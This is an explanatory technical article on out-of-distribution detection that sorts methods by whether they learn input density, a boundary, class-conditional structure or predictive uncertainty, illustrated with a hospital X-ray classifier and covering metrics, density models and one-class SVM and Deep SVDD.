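# Out-of-distribution detection methods grouped by what they learn: density, boundaries, class labels and predictive uncertainty

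## What out-of-distribution detection asks, and four things a detector can learn

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. The need is clearest for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes and usually have no option for "none of these".

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to read chest X-rays. The classifier learned from labelled images of ten known lung conditions, and a patient arrives with a pneumonia caused by a new virus. The classifier's final step, the softmax function, converts its raw outputs (the logits) into probabilities that sum to one across the ten conditions. One of the ten will get the highest probability whatever the image shows, and that probability can be high even for a meaningless image. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution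 Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a confidence of 91%. A detector runs alongside the classifier and picks out the images that should go to a doctor instead.

The hospital scenario comes from *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022). In their version, the detector runs weekly on that week's images to detect an outbreak. Doctors label the images it flags, and the new labels go back into the training data.

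### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. If X is an input and Y is its label, P(X) is the distribution of inputs regardless of label, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of labels for a given input. For X-rays, P(X) describes which images appear and how often, and P(Y|X) describes how probable each condition is for a given image.

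Inputs can be unfamiliar in two main ways. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, like the new pneumonia. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but look different, because the hospital has bought another scanner or the images are blurred. Most work on out-of-distribution detection concerns semantic shift, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, since people generally want a classifier to cope with a blurred image.

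Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far OOD inputs plainly do not. CIFAR-10, for example, is a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, count photographs of other objects as near OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far OOD. The definitions vary. An earlier version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), used "near" for semantic shift alone and "far" for semantic shift with an obvious change of style. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes are too varied to sort by meaning, Zhang and colleagues classified datasets as near or far by how badly existing detectors did on them. That is practical, but it makes the claim that detectors struggle with near OOD partly true by definition.

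The difference between near and far matters in medicine. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested detectors on unrelated images, on chest X-rays taken from the wrong angle or of children, and on correctly taken X-rays showing conditions absent from the training data. Many methods of the time handled the first two kinds, but none did significantly better than guessing on the unseen conditions.

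Whether a detector should flag a covariate shift depends on the application. Zhang and colleagues' "full-spectrum" test counts a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution and penalizes a detector for rejecting it. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, argue that in medicine, where training data are often scarce, detecting such shifts can matter more than being robust to them. One of their test sets consists of CT brain scans from a study whose MRI scans were used to train the classifier. The diagnoses are the same, so on a strict reading only the covariates have shifted. *OpenMIBOOD* still classes the CT scans as near OOD, because brain shrinkage is less clearly visible on CT and the classifier may well fail.

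### Scores, thresholds and two ways to grade a detector

A detector gives each input a numerical score and compares it with a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more familiar input. Inputs that score above the threshold go to the classifier, and the rest go to a person.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. Suppose three X-rays of known conditions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three X-rays of a new disease score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The known images at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all three new ones, and the known image at 0.4 scores above only the one at 0.2. The known image therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. A perfect detector gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5 on average. Real systems sometimes score 0.5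 too. In *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022), a commonly used chest X-ray classifier with no detector attached did so, failing to discard a single foreign image.

FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold lets through 95% of ID inputs. With only three known images, keeping 95% means keeping all of them, so the threshold must be just below 0.4. The new-disease images at 0.7 and 0.5 then also get through, and FPR@95 is two thirds. A detector can have a good AUROC and still miss many OOD inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested plain softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 classifier given unfamiliar photographs. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.953 but an FPR@95 of 34.7%. Their proposed method, ODIN, reduced the FPR@95 to 4.3%.

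FPR@95 depends on which group counts as "positive", although Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC is the same either way. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the meaning used above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so FPR@95 would literally mean the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the six X-rays, that share is one third, while the earlier meaning gives two thirds.

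Neither measure depends on how rare the OOD inputs are. In a week with 1,000 ordinary X-rays and ten of the new disease, a detector with an FPR@95 of 40% sends the doctors 56 images, of which six show the disease.

### Why a detector has to learn something else

If the hospital knew what the OOD inputs would look like, detection would be ordinary two-class classification. Write p(x) for the density of ID inputs, q(x) for the density of OOD inputs, and π for the fraction of incoming inputs that are OOD. Bayes' rule gives

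$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)},$$

which rises with the ratio q(x)/p(x). The training data carry information about p and none about q. Nobody has X-rays of a disease that does not exist yet, and the ways of being unfamiliar are, as Liang and colleagues observe, potentially infinite.

Adding a catch-all class of "other" images does not solve this problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network handled bottles and cans well because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

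So a detector learns a surrogate objective, a quantity that it can estimate from the available data and that may separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Every surrogate relies on an assumption about q, the density of unfamiliar inputs. For example, ranking inputs by p(x) alone is optimal if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the input space, because q is then constant (though what "evenly" means depends on the coordinates). If unfamiliar inputs cluster, this ranking can perform very poorly.

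### Four surrogate objectives

Țifrea and colleagues define OOD inputs, "loosely" as they put it, as all x for which P(X) is below a small constant α. They sort methods by three objectives: learning P(X), learning P(X) with the help of class labels, and learning the uncertainty of P(Y|X). Learning P(X) without labels can mean estimating the density everywhere or finding only the boundary of the region where it is high. These two approaches run into different difficulties, so we count them separately, which makes four approaches in total.

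A **density** detector fits a model to the training inputs, ignoring their labels, and uses the model's estimated log-density, log p̂(x), as the score. It flags an X-ray of the new pneumonia if the model assigns that X-ray a low density.

**Boundary.** The detector learns a function that is positive where the training inputs lie and negative elsewhere. The function doesn't need to capture how the density varies inside the region. One-class classification learns it from data that all count as normal. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a two-class classifier from known positives and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. Here, the known positives are the X-rays of known conditions, and the mixture is the week's undiagnosed images.

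**Class labels.** The overall density is a weighted sum over classes, p(x) = Σ P(y) p(x|y), so one can model the classes one at a time. The best-known example is the Mahalanobis method, from 2018. It takes the features e(x), meaning the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer, and fits a Gaussian to each class, with a mean μ for that class and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all of them. The score is

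$$s(x)=-\min_c\,\bigl(e(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(e(x)-\mu_c\bigr),$$

so an X-ray scores low when its features lie far from the centre of every known condition.

**Predictive uncertainty.** These methods measure how unsure the classifier is about the label, without modelling P(X). Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability as the score. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their result showed that a detector does not necessarily need a model of P(X). More elaborate methods try to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to know which model is right, rather than from ambiguity in the labels. They compare the predictions of several plausible models, on the reasoning that little constrains those models to agree far from the training data. A related property is calibration,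 which means that a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the X-rays it labels with 80% confidence. Calibration is relative to a distribution, so good calibration on known conditions does not guarantee good calibration on new ones.

Defining OOD by P(X) < α is open to question. Zhang and colleagues define it over inputs and labels jointly, so an OOD distribution is one that puts most of its probability where the training distribution has almost none. A new disease always meets that condition because its label never occurs in the training data, even if its X-rays look exactly like those of an old disease. By Țifrea and colleagues' definition, such X-rays would be in-distribution, and no detector given only the image could find them. P(X) can also be low when nothing has shifted, as it is for a rare presentation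 of a known disease. This is one reason Li and colleagues keep outlier detection separate from OOD detection.

Țifrea and colleagues briefly criticize the alternatives to their own approach. They write that explicit density estimation is inherently difficult in high dimensions, and that one-class and PU methods tend to produce indistinguishable representations of inliers and outliers when the ID data contain many diverse classes. They also write that Bayesian methods and methods that improve calibration do not perform as well as the others. They make no such criticism of methods that use class labels, the group in which they place their own.

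That doesn't make the criticisms wrong, but they need testing, and they differ in kind. The criticism of density concerns estimation, and leaves open whether a perfect density would solve the problem. The criticism about diverse classes concerns learned representations, which might improve. The criticism of uncertainty is based on a ranking on the benchmarks of the time. Li and colleagues, writing three years later, are harsher and less selective. They argue that distances between a classifier's features show only whether an input leads to unusual features, and that uncertainty shows only whether the classifier is unsure which known label applies, so neither tests whether the input came from another distribution.

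### What data the detector gets to see

Țifrea and colleagues sort methods along a second axis as well, by the data available beyond an ordinary ID training set.

| Extra data | In the hospital | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Past X-rays of known conditions only | One-class classification; ordinary ensembles |
| Unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD | This week's undiagnosed images | PU learning |
| Known or synthetic outliers | X-rays of hands, or artificially altered chest X-rays | Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about collected outliers |
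| Large pretraining set | A model that has already learned from millions of other images | Fine-tuned vision transformers |
| Samples of the test outliers | X-rays of the new disease itself | ODIN; the Mahalanobis method in its original form |

Țifrea and colleagues think that only the unlabelled mixture offers realistic information about the data to come. Using it, their method raised the average AUROC on Cao and colleagues' medical benchmark from 0.85 to 0.91. However, the detector must wait for a batch, and the batch must contain at least a few cases of the new class. Outliers collected in advance help when they resemble the ones that turn up later, which nobody can check beforehand. Similarly, pretraining helps most when the pretraining images share visual features with the new ones.

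Using test outliers to build a detector looks like cheating, but what counts as using them is arguable. ODIN has two settings, a temperature that flattens the softmax and the size of a small change to the input. Liang and colleagues chose both with 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, so Țifrea and colleagues class ODIN as supervised. Liang and colleagues had already reported, however, that the choice of tuning images hardly seemed to matter. In the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, some classes of the training outliers reappeared in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Their later version keeps the two sets of classes apart.

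This affects any comparison between objectives. If a boundary method with access to outliers beats a density method without them, the outliers may account for the entire difference.

### Other ways of sorting the same methods

By the count in *GradPCA* (2025), more than 15,000 publications since 2021 refer to OOD detection, and there are several ways to sort them. *GradPCA* itself proposes a split into regularity-based and abnormality-based methods. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, go by access: whether the user can retrain the model, and whether it is a large pretrained one. The most familiar scheme is the one in Yang and colleagues' survey, which sorts by technique into classification, density, distance and reconstruction. (A reconstruction method compresses an input, rebuilds it and measures how badly the copy turned out.)

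Two methods show how grouping by objective differs from the grouping in Yang and colleagues' survey. By objective, the Mahalanobis method belongs in one group, because it learns P(X) with the help of labels. The survey lists it under classification, density and distance, which is fair because the method starts from a trained classifier, fits Gaussians and computes distances. The survey also puts one-class classification under the same heading as softmax confidence, although one-class classification learns a boundary around P(X). The two can give opposite results for the same image. An X-ray that is typical of the training data but could show either of two known conditions lies well inside the boundary but gets low softmax confidence.

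Detectors that share a score formula, like those that share a technique, can learn different things. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, describe three detectors for network-shaped data that all use an "energy" score. One fits an energy model to the ID data, another adjusts a classifier's logits, and the third learns to separate ID data from outliers it generates.

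Sorting by objective also leaves borderline cases, including the method of Țifrea and colleagues. It scores an input by how much several classifiers disagree about the label, which looks like predictive uncertainty. Țifrea and colleagues put ordinary ensembles in that category, but they put their own under learning P(X) with labels. The training justifies this choice. Each classifier learns to give the whole unlabelled batch a single arbitrary label, different from the other classifiers' labels, and training stops before that label overrides what the classifier has learned about familiar images. The remaining disagreement marks inputs unlike the labelled data, which is information about P(X).

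## The case for estimating the density of the inputs, and why it is hard

If a classifier may fail on an X-ray because it is unlike any in its training data, the direct remedy is to estimate how common such X-rays were in that data. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified novel inputs as an important source of errors in neural networks, which companies hesitated to use because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He proposed using the density of the inputs to measure novelty, and tried this on a network that monitored the flow of oil through pipelines.

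There is some reason to think that predictions are more reliable where the input density is higher. In *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues studied a simple family of regression models, in which part of a prediction's error bar comes from uncertainty about the model's weights. They found that this part can be roughly inversely proportional to the input density where data are plentiful.

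### When thresholding the density is optimal

Suppose a detector may reject a fixed share of ID inputs, say 5%, and should catch as many OOD inputs as it can within that limit. Flagging a small region around x rejects ID inputs in proportion to their density p(x) and catches OOD inputs in proportion to their density q(x). The best detector therefore flags the points with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x) first and continues until it reaches the limit. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. If OOD inputs are spread evenly, q is constant, so the best detector flags the points with the lowest p(x) first.

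Bishop showed that if out-of-distribution inputs are spread evenly, the best yes-or-no decision is a threshold on p(x). Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend this result to the ranking of inputs by p(x). Thresholding p(x) is best at every false-positive rate, so no other score has a higher AUROC.

How well flagging rare inputs works depends heavily on whether the unfamiliar ones are spread evenly. Suppose a single measurement summarises each X-ray, and three equal parts of its range hold 70%, 25% and 5% of the familiar images. If the unfamiliar images are spread evenly, flagging the part with the fewest familiar images catches 33% of the unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. But if 90% of the unfamiliar images fall in the part with the most familiar images, and 5% in each of the others,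 the same rule catches only 5% of the unfamiliar images. It still wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones, so it is no better than flagging at random.

Ranking by density can be optimal even if OOD inputs aren't spread exactly evenly. By the argument of Järve and colleagues, it is optimal whenever the OOD density q(x) depends on x only through the training density p(x) and the ratio q/p falls as p rises. This holds, for example, if q is proportional to √p, a flattened version of the training distribution. But if q is proportional to p², OOD inputs are concentrated in the densest regions, and ranking by density gives the exact reverse of the best order.

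Scott and Blanchard (2009) write in *Novelty detection* that most work in the field implicitly makes the even-spread assumption, which they consider extremely unlikely to hold. Their own method learns about q from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel inputs. If the mixture contains no novel inputs, the method can learn nothing about q and falls back on density. To make this happen, they add a very small share of artificial, evenly spread points to the mixture. Any real novelties outweigh these points, but if there are none, the artificial points steer the method towards a density threshold. Järve and colleagues likewise defend density as the default when nothing is known about q.

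Whether inputs are spread evenly also depends on how one measures them. Suppose the shadows on unfamiliar X-rays have diameters spread evenly between 0 and 10 millimetres. Half of them are then under 5 millimetres across, so half of the areas are below a quarter of the maximum, and the areas are not spread evenly. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that under weak conditions some reversible change of coordinates makes p itself constant, and then a density threshold cannot separate anything.

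The ratio q/p does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Järve and colleagues conjecture that there are always coordinates in which OOD inputs are evenly spread. That may well be right, but finding those coordinates would require knowing q, which is not available to the detector.

### How different models compute a density

A density must integrate to one, so a model can raise it in one place only by lowering it elsewhere. The usual training method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model to maximize the average of log p̂(x) over the training inputs. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) point out that if the model is flexible enough and unrestricted, the best solution is an infinitely narrow spike on each training example and zero everywhere else. A detector built on this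 density would flag every new X-ray. All practical models therefore restrict the shape of p̂ in some way.

**Kernel estimators** smooth the spikes. In the form that McDonald (2017), in *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension*, analyses, the estimate from n training inputs X₁, …, Xₙ in d dimensions is

$$\hat p_h(x)=\frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\right).$$

K is a bump-shaped function, such as a Gaussian, and h is its width. An input gets a high estimated density if many training inputs lie within about h of it.

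**Autoregressive models** put the pixels in order and predict each one from those before it. The density is the product of the predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each, the log-density is a sum of 3,072 terms. Each term comes from a one-dimensional distribution, which a neural network such as PixelCNN can represent easily.

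**Normalizing flows** turn the data into something whose density is already known. A flow is a reversible function f, built from many simple layers, that maps an input x to a point z = f(x) of the same dimension. Training makes the resulting points follow a standard Gaussian. The density of x is then

$$p_X(x)=p_Z(f(x))\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant corrects for stretching and compression. If f halves all distances in one dimension, it packs the inputs twice as tightly, so their original density is half the density of the points they map to. A general determinant takes a lot of computation in thousands of dimensions, so many flows use layers that make it easy to compute. Such a layer leaves one part of the input unchanged and uses it to compute how to scale and shift the rest. The matrix of derivatives is then triangular, and its determinant is the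 product of the diagonal entries.

**Variational autoencoders** generate an image from a short code z, which a decoder network turns into pixels before adding Gaussian noise. The density of an image is an integral over all the codes that could have produced it, and nobody can compute that integral for a realistic decoder. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution q̃(z|x) of plausible codes, and this gives a lower bound:

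$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\tilde q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term on the right is high when the codes reproduce the image well. The second penalizes codes that are unusual under the model, with D_KL measuring how far apart two distributions are. Duarte and colleagues warn that the gap between the bound and the true value can be large. The bigger problem for a detector is that the gap can differ between images, so ranking images by the bound can give a different order from ranking them by density.

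**Diffusion models** learn to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to the data, and a network learns to predict the noise. Its squared prediction error, averaged over all noise levels, gives a lower bound on the log-density, much as in a variational autoencoder. A second route replaces the random denoising process with a deterministic one that has the same distribution at every noise level. An ordinary differential equation, dx/dt = v(x, t), describes it, and following the equation from the image at time 0 to nearly pure noise at time T gives

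$$\log p_0(x(0))=\log p_T(x(T))+\int_0^T\nabla\cdot v(x(t),t)\,dt.$$

The integral adds up how much the process expands or compresses space, so it plays the same role as the determinant in a normalizing flow. Software solves the equation in finite steps (50 for Järve and colleagues) and estimates the divergence ∇·v by random sampling, so the result is approximate, although it is called exact.

### How many examples a density needs

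Being able to compute p̂(x) does not make it accurate. The kernel estimator is the easiest place to see the difficulty. A wide kernel blurs the density, and if the density has two derivatives, the squared error from blurring grows like h⁴. A narrow kernel has few training inputs under it, about nh^d, and the squared error from chance is about one over that number. The total is smallest when h is close to n^(−1/(4+d)), which makes the squared error fall as

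$$n^{-4/(4+d)}.$$

No estimator can beat this rate in general. McDonald proves a lower bound on any method's error on the hardest density of a given smoothness, and kernel estimators match that bound. Setting the expression equal to 0.1 and ignoring constants gives n = 10^(1+d/4). That is about 18 examples for one dimension, about 3,200 for ten dimensions, and 10^769 for the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image.

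This is the curse of dimensionality. A parametric model, which assumes a formula for the density and only fits its parameters, has an error of about d/n. It would need about 31,000 images, fewer than the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set, but its accuracy depends on how well the formula matches the true density. McDonald also shows that the factor left out of these figures grows with d. For the error to vanish as both the dimension d and the sample size n grow, d must grow slightly more slowly than the logarithm of n.

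McDonald's example is brain imaging. A scan can have 30,000 measured points, which researchers average into 20 to 200 regions before they study how the regions depend on each other. By the formula above, even 20 regions would require a million scans.

### What structure in the data can save

The density that is hardest to estimate at a given smoothness looks nothing like a distribution of photographs, so defenders of density estimation argue that the worst case is misleading. Real data have structure that neural models are built to use.

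One kind of structure is locality. In *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024) observe that distant parts of an image give little information about each other once the region between them is known. They represent this with a graph that has one node per pixel. Two sets of pixels are independent, given a third set, if every path between them passes through the third. The important quantity is then r, the size of the largest clique, which is the largest group of pixels that are all directly connected to each other.

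If error is measured as the integral of |p − p̂| and the density is assumed only to have bounded slopes, the best rate is n^(−1/(2+d)). With structure, the best rate is n^(−1/(2+r)), and a neural network with a simple loss provably achieves n^(−1/(4+r)). The last two exponents don't depend on the size of the image.

As evidence that images fit this description, they plot pairs of pixels from 100 greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. But among images with roughly the same value at one pixel, that pixel's neighbour looks almost independent of another pixel a few steps away. This is suggestive, but the theorem assumes that whole regions are independent, which is a much stronger condition than two pixels having no visible correlation.

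Vandermeulen and colleagues illustrate their model with a photograph of 640 by 427 pixels, and suggest a graph that links pixels up to six steps apart. If diagonal steps count, the largest clique is a square of 7 by 7 pixels, so r is 49. Ignoring constants again, reaching an error of 0.1 then takes 10^51 images, compared with 10^273,282 without the structure. But 10^51 is still a large number, so this kind of locality can't be the whole explanation for why neural models work.

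The other kind of structure is low-dimensional support. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images may lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions than the full pixel space. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (2024) notes that the dimension of the surface then replaces d in the rates. Vandermeulen and colleagues cite an estimate of 25 to 40 dimensions for ImageNet, and they present locality as an addition to this idea. McDonald's formula gives a requirement of about 18 million images for 25 dimensions and 100 billion for 40. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, roughly a fourteenth of the lower figure. Both figures assume the hardest density on the surface, so an easier one could require fewer images.

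There is a separate reason for not leaning too heavily on rates in either direction. They concern the total error, while a detector depends on the estimate in places where there are no training data. Suppose a model places 99% of its probability exactly as it should and the other 1% in a tiny region that contains no familiar images. The integral of |p − p̂| is only 0.02. Yet the estimated density in that region can be higher than for any familiar image, and a detector would accept everything there. (Image models do sometimes rate OOD images above ID ones, though this is not the only possible cause.)

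Järve and colleagues' experiments show both what a neural model can gain and how unevenly it does so. They fitted several density models to the features of a trained image classifier, 512 numbers per image, and tested them on near OOD images:

| Density model | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel estimator | 0.596 | 0.507 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.709 |
| Diffusion model, by differential equation | 0.873 | 0.522 |
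| Best of six existing detectors | 0.906 | 0.837 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model performs much better than the kernel estimator, although both used the same features, and it comes close to the best existing detector. On ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes, it is barely better than chance and performs worse than a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small or poorly trained for so many classes. That is plausible, but it also means that a user with no OOD images to test on could not easily tell whether the model was working well, as on CIFAR-10, or poorly, as on ImageNet-200.

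### Data on a surface have no ordinary density

If images lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface, estimating their distribution takes fewer examples, but they have no ordinary density in the full space. The surface has no volume there, so a density that integrates to one would have to be infinite on the surface and zero off it.

Real images contain some noise, which gives the surface thickness, but the problem persists in a milder form. For example, suppose small colour images lie near a 40-dimensional surface in their 3,072-dimensional space, with Gaussian noise around it. Halving the noise's standard deviation doubles the density for each of the 3,032 directions that point away from the surface. The log-density of every image on the surface therefore rises by 3,032 × ln 2, or about 2,100, although the images' content has not changed. If some images are less noisy than others, the effect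 of noise on density can easily outweigh any difference in how common their content is.

Generative models handle the surface in different ways. Variational autoencoders add noise to the decoder's output, so every image gets a positive density. Generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a network trained to detect its fakes, usually add no noise, so they assign zero likelihood to almost all real images and are useless as density detectors even when their pictures are good. Standard normalizing flows keep all the dimensions and must compress them heavily.

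Duarte and colleagues describe newer models that learn both the surface and a density on it. Such a model can project any image onto the surface and compute the density where the image lands. A detector must also measure the distance from the image to the surface, since an image far away may project onto a typical point.

The surface makes density estimation feasible, but it also complicates Bishop's argument by removing the simplest justification for using density. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over all arrangements of pixels, practically all of them would be static, and we could catch them by checking whether an image lies near the surface, without estimating the density. But the unfamiliar X-rays that a hospital worries about are still proper X-rays, and they presumably lie on or near the same surface as the familiar ones, or on one close by. For density to be the optimal score there,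 OOD images would have to be spread evenly along the surface, a different assumption that is harder to state and even harder to check.

### What a density model offers in return

Density estimation still has a combination of practical advantages that the other objectives lack. It needs no labels, so a hospital can train on every X-ray in its archive, including those no doctor has coded. Järve and colleagues' experiments did depend on labels indirectly, because they used features from a classifier trained with labels. But also giving the diffusion model the class of each image brought no clear benefit, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.87.

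Density estimation also needs no outliers, so the developer does not have to guess what a future disease will look like or collect images to stand in for it. However, the choice of coordinates then contains a hidden assumption about the outlier distribution q.

A density model is also not tied to one classifier. If the hospital adds an eleventh condition by relabelling old images, it has to retrain the classifier but not the density model. If a new disease arrives and doctors collect enough X-rays of it, they can estimate q and divide it by the p̂ they already have to get the ratio used in the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The same model can also generate artificial images or, in physics, stand in for a slow simulator. The drawback of this generality is that p(x) depends on everything that varies between X-rays, including the grain of the scanner as much as the state of the lungs.

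## The case for learning a boundary without estimating a density

A hospital's detector only has to decide whether to accept each X-ray or send it to a doctor. That decision doesn't require knowing whether one ordinary X-ray is twice or ten times as common as another. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised more generally against solving a harder problem as a step toward an easier one when data are limited. A detector can follow this advice by learning a region that contains most ID inputs, without estimating the density inside it.

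Applying a threshold to an accurate density gives the in-distribution region, but knowing the region isn't enough to recover the density. Finding the region therefore can't be harder than estimating the density, though it may still be hard. For inputs with 3,072 dimensions, the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface whose position must be determined from the training inputs.

Many regions hold 95% of the X-rays, so a method also needs a rule for choosing one. Boundary methods look for a small or simple region. The smallest region that holds 95% of the ID inputs is the one where the density exceeds some threshold, so a perfect detector that learns this region flags the same images as a perfect density detector. Learning a boundary directly may require less data, but it still assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly, as Blanchard, Lee and Scott point out in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*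 (2010).

### Planes and spheres around the data

The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, introduced, uses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel equals an inner product between transformed inputs φ(x) and φ(x′) in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. In that space, the method looks for a plane that separates the training inputs from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

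$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle w,\varphi(x_i)\rangle\ge\rho-\xi_i,\;\;\xi_i\ge 0.$$

The vector w sets the direction of the plane and ρ its offset. Each slack variable ξ records how far a training input lies on the wrong side. The solution is a function of the original inputs,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)-\rho,$$

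which is positive inside the region and negative outside. The weights α are non-negative, sum to one and cannot exceed 1/(νn).

That cap explains the role of ν, which the user picks between 0 and 1. With 1,000 training X-rays and ν = 0.05, no weight can exceed 0.02. Every training X-ray outside the boundary has the full 0.02, and the weights sum to one, so at most 50 can be outside. The cap also means that at least 50 X-rays must have nonzero weight. These are the support vectors, and they all lie on the boundary or outside it. The bound on the share outside holds exactly for the training X-rays, but for new X-rays that share approaches ν only with enough data.

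With a Gaussian kernel, f is a weighted sum of bumps, like a kernel density estimator. At ν = 1, every training input has weight 1/n, so f and the estimator rank inputs identically. At small ν, most of the weights can be zero, and the remaining bumps are at the edge of the region. f then describes where the region ends, but its values deep inside mean little.

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclose the data in a sphere instead. Their method, SVDD, finds the smallest sphere with centre c and radius R that contains most of the transformed inputs:

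$$\min_{R,c,\xi}\;R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\varphi(x_i)-c\|^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\;\;\xi_i\ge 0.$$

Here too, ν limits the share of training inputs left outside. If a few negative examples are available, SVDD can use them to tighten the sphere. With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods are equivalent because every φ(x) has length one. All transformed inputs therefore lie on the surface of a single sphere, and cutting that surface with a plane or another sphere gives the same kind of cap.

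Both methods have trouble with large image collections. The kernel matrix has a value for every pair of training inputs, or 2.5 billion values for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A bigger problem is that a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels compares images position by position, so an X-ray and a copy shifted by a few pixels can get a low similarity score. Users of these methods traditionally designed better features by hand.

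### Deep SVDD, and how it can collapse

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the fixed transformation with a neural network and trained it for the purpose. Their method, Deep SVDD, adjusts the network's weights W so that the training inputs land close to a centre c:

$$\min_{W}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\varphi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|^2.$$

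The second term keeps the weights small. The score of a new input is −‖φ(x; W) − c‖², so inputs that land far from the centre count as unfamiliar. Ruff and colleagues reason that the network must extract the features that varied images share in order to bring them close to one point, and that an anomalous image without those features will land elsewhere. A second version keeps the radius R and the parameter ν.

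However, the objective has a much easier solution, which is to map every input to c. The distance on the training data is then zero, but an X-ray of a foot gets the same perfect score as an X-ray of a chest. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that certain design choices make it an optimal solution.

Suppose a network with a single weight outputs wx + b and is trained to keep its outputs close to a centre of 2. The training inputs are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Setting w = 0 and b = 2 maps every input exactly to the centre, so the detector can't tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Without the bias term b, the best choice is w ≈ 1.99, which gives outputs of about 1.79, 1.99 and 2.19. An unfamiliar input of 3 then maps to about 6, far enough from the centre for the detector to flag it.

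Deep SVDD therefore has no bias terms in any layer. The centre c has to stay fixed during training, because otherwise the network could set all its weights to zero and move the centre to the resulting constant output. Ruff and colleagues set c to the mean output of the untrained network on some training data, after checking that it differs from the output with all weights at zero. The activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside each layer, also have to be unbounded. A bounded one can saturate, giving practically the same output for every input, and so act as a bias term.

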